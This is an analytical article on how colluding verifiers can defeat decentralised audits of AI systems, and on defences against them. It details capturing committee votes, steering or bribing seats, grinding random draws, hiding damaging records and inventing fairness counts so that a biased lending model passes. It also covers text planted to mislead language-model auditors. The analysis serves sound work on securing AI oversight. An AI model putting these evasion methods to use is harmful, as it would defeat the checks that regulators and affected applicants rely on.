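# Colluding verifiers in the decentralised verification of AI systems: attacks and defences

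## How decentralised verification works and where collusion enters

In decentralised verification, several separate parties check claims about an AI system. Each examines the system and reports a result, and a rule agreed in advance turns the reports into a verdict. The usual alternative is a single auditor (a firm, a regulator or an in-house team) whose word everyone else has to accept. The parties that check the system are called verifiers, or auditors in many papers, and its developer, provider or operator is the audited party.

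Decentralised verification works only if the verifiers are independent in practice as well as formally. Collusion is coordination among verifiers, or between verifiers and the audited party, to report something other than what honest checking would find. The colluding verifiers form a coalition, which can get a false result accepted or suppress a true one.

### Why one auditor is thought insufficient

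*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditing the reasoning of language models through a network of programs, models and people. It calls a lone auditor, whether a human expert or another language model, a "single point of failure". An attacker who deceives that auditor, for instance by planting text to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions, deceives everyone who relies on it.

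Collusion can also enter when the audited party pays its verifiers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade auditors by who controls them. From lowest to highest, the grades are self-review, a second team in the same reporting line, a separate organisation that the audited party pays, and an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. They note that the audited party pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. Adding verifiers does not fix this by itself, because a party that pays seven auditors can capture them about as easily as it could capture one.

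A single auditor may also have too little data. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) split a set of online comments among 20 honest auditors, who each used their share to estimate, on a scale from −1 to 1, how differently a language model treated two groups. When the auditors held similar data, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile of their estimates was 0.14. When each held a lopsided sample, the gap was 1.81, nearly the whole scale, and many auditors got the direction of the disparity wrong. Real auditors normally hold lopsided samples, because a hospital or an employer sees only its own patients or applicants. Pooling the data solves the problem if the auditors report their data truthfully.

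### What verifiers check

The simplest thing to check is execution, meaning whether the provider ran the model it says it ran. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for language models that run on strangers' computers, addresses the problem that a provider saves money by secretly substituting a smaller or cruder model. A verifier can rerun the computation and compare the numbers inside the model, allowing for small differences between makes of chip.

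A verifier measures fairness, a property of the model's behaviour, by sending the model questions. Biswas and colleagues use demographic parity, which is the rate of positive decisions for one group minus the rate for another. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B, the difference is 0.15. Whoever commissions the audit sets a tolerance, say 0.05 either way, and the model passes if the estimate falls within it.

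Verifiers can also judge a reasoning trace, the written steps by which a model reaches its answer. In a clinical example from *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the same proposal, two models compute a patient's stroke-risk score and both get the correct value, 2, so a verifier who checked only the answer would pass both. One model applies all eight rules to the right facts. The other confuses the patient's age with his weight and a blood value, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test even though the notes state it directly.

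Finally, a verifier may check the conduct of an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during and after the event. Zhao and colleagues (2026) work through a hypothetical case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends, and a verifier must determine from the logs whether that was true.

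These tasks differ in how far one verifier can reproduce another's result. Honest verifiers who rerun the same computation get nearly the same numbers, but those who measure fairness with their own private questions may not, and experts reading the same argument may disagree. A verifier can more easily lie about a result that is hard to reproduce, because others may take the discrepancy for an honest difference.

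### The lender and the tools

Suppose a lender uses a model to accept or refuse loan applications. It claims that version 4 of the model made every decision in March, and that approval rates for two groups of applicants differ by no more than 5 percentage points. A register lists 100 verifiers, of whom 30 secretly collude. A committee of seven verifiers drawn from the register audits the lender and puts its evidence in a shared store that regulators and other verifiers can read. If the draw is random, the committee includes about two colluders on average.

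These schemes rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash.

A commitment uses a hash to fix data without revealing it. A verifier first publishes the hash of its verdict and later publishes the verdict itself, so anyone can check that the two match. If the verdict is just "pass" or "fail", the verifier has to mix in a random number before hashing. Otherwise, someone could hash both words and see which one matches.

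A verifier uses a secret key to add a digital signature to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the message came from that verifier and that nobody has changed it since.

A Merkle tree extends the commitment to many records at once. It hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root. With four audit reports, and H standing for the hash function, the tree looks like this:

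```
                   root = H(h12, h34)
                  /                  \
        h12 = H(h1, h2)          h34 = H(h3, h4)
          /         \              /         \
   h1 = H(R1)   h2 = H(R2)   h3 = H(R3)   h4 = H(R4)
       |            |            |            |
   report R1    report R2    report R3    report R4
```

Suppose a regulator knows only the root and wants to check that R3 is among the reports. The store provides R3, h4 and h12. The regulator hashes R3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the outcome with the root. The check needs two extra hashes for four records and about 20 for a million.

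The root must be kept where no single party can rewrite it, so many schemes put it on a blockchain. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, describes a ledger shared by a community of users, in which nobody can change a published transaction under normal operation. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it, for example to count votes or pay verifiers. Stake is a deposit that a verifier locks up in such a contract, and slashing is the confiscation of that deposit once misconduct is established. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a stated computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs.

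Hashes, signatures and ledgers protect a report only after a verifier has written it. If the verifier records the lender's gap as 3 points when it is 15, these tools will preserve the false figure.

### One audit from claim to reader

An audit begins with a claim. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when its maker has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it cannot be audited. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records settle a given claim. The lender must likewise name the model version, the month, the tolerance and the sources of evidence. A coalition with a say in the wording could narrow the claim until it excludes the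 unfair decisions.

The next step is to select the verifiers, who register, lock up their stakes and wait for a draw. Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function, which produces an unpredictable number and a proof that nobody chose it by hand. Outsiders can therefore recompute who should have been on the committee. A coalition could still win seats in a fair draw by enrolling enough members, or it could corrupt whoever runs the draw.

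The seven verifiers then check the lender's model by sending it applications, rerunning some of its past decisions, or reading its logs. Here a coalition could warn the lender which applications are tests, or skip the work and invent the results.

Each verifier signs a report. In both TRUST and VeriLLM, verifiers first publish commitments to their verdicts and reveal the verdicts only after all commitments are in, so that nobody can wait to see the others' verdicts and copy them. This does not stop a coalition that agreed on its answer beforehand, because its members can all commit to the same false verdict.

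A smart contract can combine the verifiers' reports by counting votes, and in TRUST it also pays accurate verifiers and slashes others. When the reports are statistics, the natural method is to add them up. In Biswas and colleagues' design, each auditor collects the signed figures and adds them itself, because anyone who compromised a central server could dictate the outcome. A coalition with four of the seven seats can decide a majority vote, but it may need far fewer if the rule adds up statistics.

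Evidence takes up a lot of space, so schemes rarely store it on the blockchain. TRUST puts only identifiers, hashes and votes on the chain. It keeps encrypted reasoning traces in IPFS, a network of computers that stores each document under an address derived from its hash. A coalition that controlled this storage could let the evidence disappear, leaving a hash on the chain but no evidence to check against it.

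The reader comes last, and may be a regulator, a journalist or an applicant whom the lender turned down. Most readers will look only at the verdict, and a few will follow it back to the evidence. A coalition that keeps the record could show the regulator one version and the applicant another, which is known as a split view.

### Falsifying a result and hiding one

The auditing standard ISA 315, which Zhao and colleagues borrow from, separates two questions about any set of records: whether the recorded events happened, and whether every event was recorded. The related properties of a digital log are integrity, which means that nobody has altered its entries, and completeness, which means that it contains everything it should.

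If four colluders sign reports putting the lender's gap at 3 points, they have falsified the result. A result can also be hidden, as when an honest verifier finds the gap of 15 points but its report never reaches the store. Every remaining entry is still genuine, every signature is valid, and the Merkle root matches. Zhao and colleagues observe that no field in a log reveals an event that was never written. Only a second record with a different writer can reveal it. In the email case, that record is the log of the mail gateway, which every outgoing message has to pass through.

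The effect of hiding records depends on the verifier's decision rule. Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts: contradicted, supported and undecidable. One authenticated violation contradicts a claim, even if other records are missing. A claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records cover every action in scope and that each action conforms. Any other claim is undecidable. In the constructed case, one email went out after somebody clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the authorisation server's complete log for the period contains no approval for it, which alone contradicts the firm's claim. Another email was sent during an hour for which the server's log was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether it broke the policy.

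Under this rule, a coalition that suppresses the only damaging record changes the verdict from "contradicted" to "undecidable". The coalition gets a pass only if the reader takes missing records as a sign that nothing is wrong, or if it can also forge the evidence of coverage. I suspect many readers would take missing records that way.

 A page of unbroken approvals looks the same whether or not something is missing from it.

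### Laziness, error and false identities

Verifiers can give wrong reports without colluding, perhaps most often because they are lazy and report without checking. Wang and colleagues explain that because most providers are honest most of the time, a verifier who answers "correct" without checking is usually right and avoids the work. This incentive is usually called the verifier's dilemma. Huang and colleagues put the share of sound segments in a typical reasoning trace at 70 to 85%, so a verifier who approves everything can keep a passable record. If many verifiers do this, the rate at which faulty segments are accepted can nearly double.

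They propose planting segments with known errors to see who approves them. This catches verifiers who do not check, but not a colluder who checks carefully, flags every planted error it finds, and lies only about the lender. A lazy verifier can also help a coalition without joining it. For example, three colluders and one verifier who approves everything form a majority on a panel of seven.

Honest error is different again. In an illustrative calculation, Huang and colleagues let language models err 5% of the time and human auditors 30%, and count the 10% of human seats that are malicious separately. Such calculations are simplest when errors are independent, and often they are not. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine language models acting as judges, from seven model families, carried roughly two independent votes between them. The formula they use is

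n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of verifiers, ρ the correlation between their mistakes, and n_eff the number of independent verifiers they are worth. Seven verifiers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.75. So seven identical wrong reports may show only that the verifiers used the same model. A lone deviant report proves just as little, because an honest auditor with unusual applicants will get unusual figures.

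In a Sybil attack, one person registers under many names. If the 30 colluders in the register are one individual, there is no agreement to uncover or break up, so the defence has to come at registration. Biswas and colleagues admit only auditors whose identity the others know. Requiring a stake makes each extra name cost money, which deters a poor attacker more than a rich one.

Papers also differ on who colludes with whom. Wang and colleagues consider verifiers who conspire with each other or with the provider. Biswas and colleagues assume that all adversaries work for the provider but do not share data or strategy with each other. A defence tested only against such uncoordinated adversaries may fail against adversaries who coordinate.

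### Two assumptions about honesty

Schemes for decentralised verification generally rely on one of two assumptions about how many verifiers are honest. The honest-majority assumption is that more than half of a stated group follow the protocol. In the lender's case, it holds for the register, where 70 of the 100 verifiers are honest, but it can fail for the seven-member committee. Using Wang and colleagues' formula for counting the possible committees, the coalition gets four or more of the seven seats in about 12% of random draws. Wang and colleagues therefore assume an honest majority only in the register, and let a provider whom the first committee rejects appeal to a larger one.

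The one-honest-verifier assumption is much weaker, since a single honest, active verifier is enough to expose a false result. Colluders take all seven seats in only about one draw in 7,900. Wang and colleagues also make this assumption for the case where an adversary tries to silence verifiers, and there they require the honest verifier to be available too.

On those odds the second assumption looks far safer, but unlike the first, it requires the honest verifier to be able to prove its point to people who have no reason to trust it. If the dispute is over which model the lender ran, the verifier can point to the disputed part of the computation and others can repeat it. But nobody can inspect anyone else's data in a dispute over fairness where each verifier used private applications. If one verifier reports the true gap of 15 points and the other six report 3, the honest one then looks wrong.

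## Committee votes: how they are captured and how random selection and appeals help

A coalition that wants the lender to pass needs four of the seven seats on the committee. When the draw is random, it cannot choose those seats, so its chances depend on the size of the register, the number of colluders and the size of the committee. Wang and colleagues warn that a coalition with only a modest share of the network can still capture a small committee. How often this happens follows from counting the possible committees. If a register lists N verifiers, K of them collude, and the committee has m seats, then

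P(capture) = Σ C(K, k) × C(N − K, m − k) / C(N, m), summed over every k greater than m/2,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The lender's register allows about 16.0 billion different committees of seven. Exactly four colluders sit on 1.50 billion of them, five on 344 million, six on 42 million and seven on 2 million. That makes 1.89 billion captured committees, or 11.8%.

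The size of the coalition matters a great deal. With 10 colluders in the register the chance falls to 0.16%, and with 40 it rises to 28%. Larger committees also help, though a few extra seats do little:

| Committee size | Chance of capture in one audit | Chance of at least one capture in 12 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 87% |
| 7 | 11.8% | 78% |
| 15 | 3.7% | 36% |
| 21 | 1.4% | 16% |
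| 31 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The last column assumes a fresh draw from the same register for each audit. Repeated audits can work against the coalition. If one honest verdict is enough to expose the lender, a lender that is unfair all year has to get past every committee, and its chance of passing even two audits is 1.4%. But a register that serves 100 lenders, each audited once, will produce about 12 captured committees, and any unfair lender that the coalition favours will get a false pass if it is assigned one of them.

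The colluders also know each other, so they can count their seats before anyone votes. They can vote honestly unless they hold at least four seats, which is a majority. A coalition that does this is never outvoted, and its members have records as good as anyone else's.

Requiring five of the seven votes for a pass lowers the chance of a false pass to 2.4%. But any three colluders can then block a pass that the lender deserves, and 35% of draws include at least three. A coalition working for the lender's competitor would therefore prefer this stricter rule.

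### Votes on segments of reasoning

TRUST, Huang and colleagues' proposal for auditing written reasoning, uses a strict threshold and spreads the decision over many small committees. A language model first sorts a reasoning trace into five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations such as a multiplication. It then splits each level into segments and records which ones depend on others. Programs check arithmetic and code, language models judge ordinary reasoning steps, and human experts judge the difficult ones. In the April 2026 version, Huang and colleagues expect programs to do 60 to 70% of the checks, language models 25 to 35%, and people 5 to 10%.

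Each segment has a committee that votes to pass or fail it. In the April version, the segment passes if the auditors who approve it hold at least 66% of the committee's stake. The whole trace passes if the approved segments carry a large enough share, β, of the total weight, where a segment's weight depends on the type of auditor that checked it.

The analysis estimates how often a committee judges a segment correctly. It assumes that each seat is malicious with probability ρ, in which case it always votes wrongly, and that an honest auditor makes a mistake with probability ε. A seat therefore votes correctly with probability (1 − ρ)(1 − ε). The analysis treats seats as independent, counts them equally regardless of stake, and considers the committee right if at least 66% of its seats vote correctly.

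For human auditors, the paper sets ε at 0.30 and ρ at 0.10, so each auditor votes correctly 63% of the time. A committee of five needs at least four correct votes. Huang and colleagues put the chance of that at 84.7%, but their formula gives 39%. The lower figure mainly affects sound segments, which need those four correct votes to pass. A faulty segment passes only if at least four auditors wrongly approve it, which happens 6.6% of the time.

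According to the analysis, accuracy on whole traces is above 99.99% when β is between 0.55 and 0.75. The measured accuracy was 72.4%, even with no adversaries.

### What the experiments tested

That measurement comes from the October 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, who used 200 samples from a dataset that labels each reasoning step as right or wrong. They compared TRUST with single language models and with groups of models that vote on the whole trace. They then simulated malicious auditors by flipping a share of the votes on segments.

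| Votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote of models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 70.2% | 66.8% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| 15% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 2.0 |

TRUST's advantage shrinks by almost half as corruption grows in the figures Huang and colleagues report, although they conclude that it widens. At 20% corruption, the advantage is also smaller than the spread they report for TRUST (±3.8 points). Flipping votes indiscriminately is also a weak simulation of collusion, because a real coalition would cast its false votes only on the segments that decide the verdict.

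In a smaller experiment, fifteen doctoral students in computer science worked with models and programs to audit the reasoning on ten school maths problems. The combined system had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for human auditors on their own. F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1.

The experiment measured accuracy rather than resistance to collusion, but one result is still relevant to collusion. When Huang and colleagues cut the traces at random points or into pieces of fixed length, the score fell to 0.40, below most of the single models. The language model that cuts the traces may therefore influence the verdict more than any individual voter. No committee votes on its work, so a coalition that controlled it might be able to sway the verdict without holding any committee seats.

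### Where the 30% comes from

Both versions of the paper claim that TRUST gives correct results with up to 30% malicious participants, although the vote-flipping experiment stops at 20%. The 30% figure appears to be based on the voting threshold. If 66% of the votes are enough, the right answer can still win with up to 34% of the committee against it.

That argument works only if honest auditors never make mistakes. If 30% of human seats are malicious and honest humans are wrong 30% of the time, a seat votes correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Because this is below one half, adding seats makes a majority vote less reliable. Under the 66% threshold, a large human committee is reliable only if fewer than about 6% of its seats are malicious.

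The argument also depends on the committee having the same share of colluders as the register, but a small committee often has a different share. On a seven-seat committee with the 66% threshold, three colluders can stop the honest members from reaching the five votes they need. As calculated above, 35% of draws include at least three colluders.

Huang and colleagues also assume that only human seats can be malicious, so they set ρ to zero for programs and language models. But somebody runs each of those systems and locks up a stake for it, and that person can make it return any vote. The lender's 30 colluders could register as operators of language models. They would then get a share of about a third of all checks, in a part of the system where the analysis assumes there are no colluders.

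### Steering, speed and bribes

Independence between seats keeps the calculated failure rates low. Suppose 20 segments each go to a human committee of five, and colluders hold 10 of the 100 seats. If the colluders are seated at random, a given committee has four or more of them about once in 3,900 cases. If they can choose where to sit, they can fill every seat on two committees.

Colluders may need to capture only one committee. Under the October rule, a trace with one fatal error among 20 equally weighted segments passes at β = 0.6 even if every auditor flags the error. The April version fixes this by also requiring every segment on the path from the goal to the final answer to pass. This is an improvement, but the verdict on such a trace now depends on the one committee that checks the faulty segment, and the other 19 committees cannot correct its decision.

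Colluders can get onto the committee they want in several ways. The April version draws auditors in proportion to their stake from those who are available and of the right type, and it also considers the segment's subject. A coalition can claim a rare speciality, move its stake there and stay available at all hours. A larger stake also raises both the chance of selection and the weight of the vote. On a committee of five, two colluders with 4 tokens each hold 73% of the stake and outvote three honest auditors with 1 token each.

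Measures that speed up audits can also help a coalition. Huang and colleagues suggest assigning spare auditors and counting only the first valid responses. Colluders who have already agreed on an answer will respond first, since they have nothing to check. If the lender's audit assigned ten verifiers and counted the first seven votes, the coalition would need only four members among the ten, and its chance of capturing the vote would rise from 11.8% to 34.6%.

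A random draw offers no protection against a coalition that forms afterwards. An adversary who can bribe four of the seven chosen verifiers needs no members in the register beforehand. TRUST records on the blockchain which auditors are responsible for which segments, and if the adversary can read that record before the vote ends, they know whom to approach. Hiding the committee members' identities until they have voted would make bribery harder, as would a short voting period.

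### Why hiding votes does not stop an agreement

TRUST hides votes with the commitments described in the previous section. An auditor who commits a vote but fails to reveal it forfeits the stake for that round, so auditors cannot withdraw without penalty after seeing how the others voted.

Hiding the votes does not stop all copying. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the hash covers only the vote and the random number, so a lazy auditor could post another auditor's hash as its own, wait for that auditor to reveal, and then reveal the same two values. Including the auditor's identity in the hashed data would prevent this.

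Colluders who agreed on "pass" beforehand have no need to copy each other's votes. The contract cannot distinguish them from four verifiers who did the work and reached the same conclusion. The public reveal also lets the coalition's organiser check whether each member voted as promised.

### Asking for numbers as well as verdicts

VeriLLM makes it harder to submit a bare verdict, because verifiers also have to reveal parts of their computation. It is designed for large language models split into blocks of layers, where each participating computer registers to run one block. A coordinator called the scheduler handles each request in these steps:

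1. The scheduler draws one computer to run each block and several others to verify it, using a verifiable random function whose input includes a hash of the request.
2. The chosen computers generate the reply. Each signs a Merkle root of its hidden states, which are the numbers that one block passes to the next.
3. The verifiers recompute their block on the finished text. Each publishes a Merkle root of its own hidden state for the last token (a word or part of a word).
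4. Only now does the scheduler send the verifiers the provider's hidden states. Each verifier compares them with its own and commits to a verdict.
5. The random function selects positions in the last hidden state. The verifiers reveal their verdicts and their numbers at those positions, with Merkle proofs that the numbers belong to the roots they published earlier.
6. A smart contract counts the verdicts and checks the numbers.

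Verifying a reply takes much less computation than generating it because the text already exists. A language model has to generate a reply one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it, but a verifier can process all the tokens in one parallel pass. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1% of the computation used to generate the reply. In their test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the verifiers' pass took 33 of the 1,372 milliseconds that a request needed. This makes larger committees practical. At 1% each, 31 verifiers would use less than a third of the original computation and would reduce the lender's capture risk to 0.2%.

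If a fraction α of a false hidden state's entries are visibly wrong, the state passes checks at n randomly sampled positions with probability at most (1 − α)^n. Sampling n ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ) positions is enough to keep this probability below δ. For α = 10% and δ = 0.1%, 70 positions are enough.

The order of the steps limits bribery. A verdict of "correct" counts only if the verifier's revealed numbers match the provider's. A verifier who accepts a bribe after step 3 has already committed to honest numbers. If the provider cheated, those numbers won't match the provider's, so a verdict of "correct" won't count. A coalition that includes the provider avoids this by getting the provider's false hidden states in advance and committing to those.

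Colluders can exploit the random draw by registering for the same block, because operators choose which block to register for and each block's verifiers are drawn only from the computers registered for it. Suppose the 70 honest verifiers in the lender's register spread evenly over five blocks, 14 to each, and all 30 colluders join the same one. They then make up 30 of its 44 members and capture a committee of seven 87% of the time. Wang and colleagues assume an honest majority in the pool of possible verifiers for each task, but an honest majority in the whole register does not guarantee one in each pool.

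The scheduler could also cheat, because it holds the secret key of the random function and can work out the committee for any request before submitting it. If it colludes with whoever writes the requests, they can keep changing a space or a comma until they get a committee they like. With an 11.8% chance of success per attempt, this takes eight or nine tries on average. The published proof would show only that the scheduler computed the last draw correctly. Adding a random number that the scheduler could not know in advance would prevent this.

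The first version of the paper had another weakness. A majority vote against the provider stood only if a set share of the verifiers, 70% in the example, had hidden states that agreed with each other. Otherwise, the provider was accepted by default, though a verifier could still submit a zero-knowledge proof against it. Taken literally, that rule lets three colluders on a committee of seven get a dishonest provider accepted by default, because the four honest verifiers make up only 57%. An appendix in the later version requires agreement among a bare majority instead.

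The tests of VeriLLM provide little evidence about coalitions. Wang and colleagues ran the system on ten machines and injected four kinds of misconduct: a compressed model, a reply cut short, output from a smaller model, and verifiers who skipped the work. The system detected each more than 99.8% of the time, but none of the four involved a group of verifiers agreeing on false numbers. In a separate test, collusion succeeded 6.4 times as often without the random draw.

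### Why one appeal is supposed to be enough

If the committee rejects a provider, the provider can appeal once to a larger committee. The appendix that defends this rule first works out how large the second committee should be. Let r be the share of honest verifiers and μ the small chance that an honest recomputation falls outside the tolerance for numerical noise. A committee of m′ verifiers reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ξ if

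m′ > ln(1/ξ) / (2 (r(1 − μ) − 1/2)²).

With 70% honest verifiers, a negligible μ and a target of 99%, the formula gives a committee size of 58. This is larger than necessary for a small register like the lender's, where a committee of 31 would exceed the 99% target. A committee of 61 could not be captured at all, because the register's 30 colluders could never form a majority. But the required size grows quickly as the honest majority shrinks, and with 55% honest verifiers it is more than 920.

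The argument also depends on who will appeal. In Wang and colleagues' example, an accepted provider earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. An appeal costs 8, refunded if the provider wins. A rejected provider therefore moves from −2 to +6 if its appeal succeeds and to −10 if it fails. Since the possible gain and loss are both 8, an appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 50%. An honest provider has a 99% chance of winning before the larger committee and will appeal, while a dishonest one has a 1% chance and will not. The larger committee is reliable enough that a further appeal would add little.

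The right to appeal protects an honest provider from a committee that wrongly rejects it. The lender's coalition wants a false pass, and a lender that receives one has no reason to appeal. The appendix briefly mentions that any verifier can dispute a result, but the example sets a price only for appeals by the provider. Under its payment rules, the three honest members of a captured committee would each lose 2 units for disagreeing with the majority. Letting them call the larger committee at a modest cost would allow false passes to be challenged too, though it would also invite some pointless appeals.

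The payments discourage cheating. A provider that cheats, and passes only when the coalition captures the committee, loses about 1 unit per task on average, while an honest provider earns close to 6. That difference should be enough to deter a provider whose main income is these payments, but it matters much less to a lender with a whole loan business at stake.

The paper's trust assumption also changed between versions. The first version claimed security with one honest verifier per task, because an outvoted verifier could prove the error with a zero-knowledge proof. The later version assumes an honest majority in the pool and relies on the appeal to correct a bad draw, although its censorship section and list of limitations still refer to one honest verifier. If four colluders approve the lender, the three remaining honest verifiers satisfy the first version's assumption, but they can overturn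 the result only if the proof is practical to produce. The honest majority in the pool helps them only if somebody calls a second committee.

### Verifiers that share a model

All these calculations assume that honest verifiers err independently, which is often untrue of verifiers that use language models. Suppose seven such verifiers each err 5% of the time and the committee needs five correct votes. If their errors are independent, the committee falls short in about 0.4% of cases. If all seven run the same underlying model and always err together, it falls short in 5% of cases, the same error rate as a single verifier. An attacker who finds a text that causes the model to err then controls all seven votes without recruiting anyone.

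Some measurements suggest that this is a serious problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite the finding, mentioned earlier, that nine language models used as judges were worth about two independent votes. By the formula they use, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors, at which a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.3 independent votes. The nine models came from seven different families, so choosing models from different developers is evidently not enough to make their errors independent. They also cite an older, well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict.

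Models can also favour their own work. Huang and colleagues had two language models judge each other's reasoning traces and their own on 200 questions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, approved its own traces 44.4 percentage points more often than those of a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek model approved its own traces 11.3 points less often than those of GPT-OSS-20B. TRUST hides the origin of each segment to counter such biases, but it judged only 34.1% of these traces correctly, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B alone.

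Ghanem and Al-Bander explain why a larger panel does not solve this. Let γ be the probability that something the auditors share with the audited system, such as a base model, hides a fault from all of them. Let q be the probability that each auditor independently misses a fault that is not hidden in this way. With k auditors, the fault escapes with probability γ + (1 − γ)q^k, which falls towards γ as k grows but never below it. If γ is 10% and q is 20%, seven auditors still miss just over 10% of faults. One auditor with nothing in common with the system can do better. If it and the audited system each independently miss 28% of faults, only 7.8% escape both.

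They use this reasoning to support a grading scheme, published in September 2026, that scores an audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence:

- Principal independence depends on who appoints and pays the auditor, on the scale described in the previous section.
- Substrate independence depends on how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, including the base model, training data, tools and hosting. An auditor that runs the same model scores 0, and a person who redoes the check scores 3.
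- Evidence independence depends on who could have falsified the records. The agent's own account scores 0, and logs that the provider could alter score 1. Records with a Merkle root held by an outside witness score 2. A score of 3 requires records made inside hardware that certifies which program ran.

An audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays the lender's seven verifiers, and an outside witness keeps the Merkle root of their evidence. If the verifiers rely on the same base model as the lender, the audit still gets 0. The rule is harsh, since the same audit with self-appointed verifiers and no records would also get 0, but it stops an auditor from using good records to make up for a shared blind spot.

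The scheme's numbers are less certain than its logic. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, in which a company's own team uses a second agent and the provider's logs, finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure depends on their unmeasured assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that the internal team reports a fault 60% of the time.

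The scheme also assumes that the people behind an audit do not collude through channels that the grades do not cover. Seven verifiers could therefore score 3 on every axis even if four of them had agreed on the verdict beforehand.

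## Behavioural audits: fabricated statistics and leaked test questions

When a committee votes on the lender, each verifier contributes one verdict. In a fairness audit the verifiers can pool their evidence instead, which makes sense when each holds only a small and lopsided set of applications. In the design by Biswas and colleagues, each auditor puts its own private questions to the model and reports four counts. A is the number of questions about people in group A, and a is the number of those that received a positive decision. B and b are the same counts for group B. The auditors add up all the reports, and their estimate of demographic parity is

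a/A − b/B.

Adding up the verifiers' counts can give a very different answer from averaging their estimates. Suppose one verifier sees a branch of the lender that approves 80% of applicants in both groups, and another sees a branch that approves 30% of both. Neither finds a gap. But if the first branch has 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B, and the second has the reverse, the lender as a whole approves 35% of group A and 75% of group B. Demographic parity concerns everyone the model serves, so the correct gap is −0.40, whereas averaging the two local estimates gives zero.

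Auditors share counts because their questions may be medical records or job applications that they cannot disclose, so nobody else can check the counts. A proof that the statistics are well formed would not establish that the model gave the answers being counted.

### One invented report

Suppose the honest auditors' counts add up to 200 positive decisions out of 1,000 for group A and 430 out of 1,000 for group B. The estimate is 0.20 − 0.43 = −0.23, which is outside a tolerance of ±0.05. A colluding auditor then reports 1,000 negative decisions for group B without having asked the model anything. Group B's rate falls to 430/2,000, or 0.215, and the estimate becomes −0.015, so the model passes.

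A much smaller lie would also work. The colluder could instead invent 291 positive decisions for group A, which would raise that group's rate to 38% and bring the estimate just inside the tolerance.

Biswas and colleagues simulated the first kind of lie on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that a language model had sorted into toxic and acceptable. The model flagged 21% of comments mentioning Christians as toxic and 44% of those mentioning Muslims. With 20 honest auditors, two lying auditors were enough to make the model look fair, and a third pushed the estimated gap past zero. None of the invented figures was larger than the largest honest one.

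A single colluder on the lender's committee of seven is enough to distort the result. Suppose each verifier contributes 150 applications from each group, and the lender actually approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. If one verifier reports 30 approvals in group A and 113 in group B, the gap between the pooled approval rates falls from 15 points to just under 5. A coalition wins a majority vote in 11.8% of random committee draws, but 92.5% of draws include at least one colluder.

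### Why the median and the trimmed mean fail

A common protection against false reports is to take the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both work well when honest verifiers get similar results. Suppose five honest verifiers find gaps between −0.25 and −0.21, in steps of 0.01, and two colluders report large positive gaps. The colluders move the median only from −0.23 to −0.22. If the honest verifiers instead find −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.1, the same two colluders move the median from −0.2 to 0.

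Honest results spread out this widely when auditors serve different populations, and then the median can be wrong even if nobody lies. In one simulation by Biswas and colleagues with no attackers, a model with a true gap of −0.148 passed as fair in 15% of audits under the median and 20% under the trimmed mean. Changing the amount trimmed did not solve the problem.

They also varied how much the auditors' data differed, with three liars for every ten honest auditors. The median's error stayed below 0.03 when the data were nearly alike but reached 0.26 when they were very different, which is more than enough to hide the lender's gap.

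### How Auditopus limits and weighs reports

Auditopus, which Biswas and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps the pooled counts but collects them in rounds. In each round, every auditor draws a fixed number of unused questions (300 in the main tests) at random from its private set, puts them to the model and adds the results to its running totals. It signs the totals together with the round number and sends them to a few other auditors, who pass them on unchanged.

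The fixed budget stops an attacker from submitting one enormous report. Within that budget, the attacker can still write anything. Suppose the pooled estimate is too negative, and the attacker wants to raise it as far as possible with n invented questions. Its best report gives every person in group A a positive decision and everyone in group B a negative one, because any other answer would raise the estimate less. The attacker then has only one choice left, the number y of questions to assign to group A. The estimate becomes

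φ(y) = (a + y)/(A + y) − b/(B + n − y).

The attacker can do this without access to the model by trying every y from 0 to n. If the extreme answers would push the estimate above zero, the attacker mixes positive and negative decisions to bring it as close to zero as possible.

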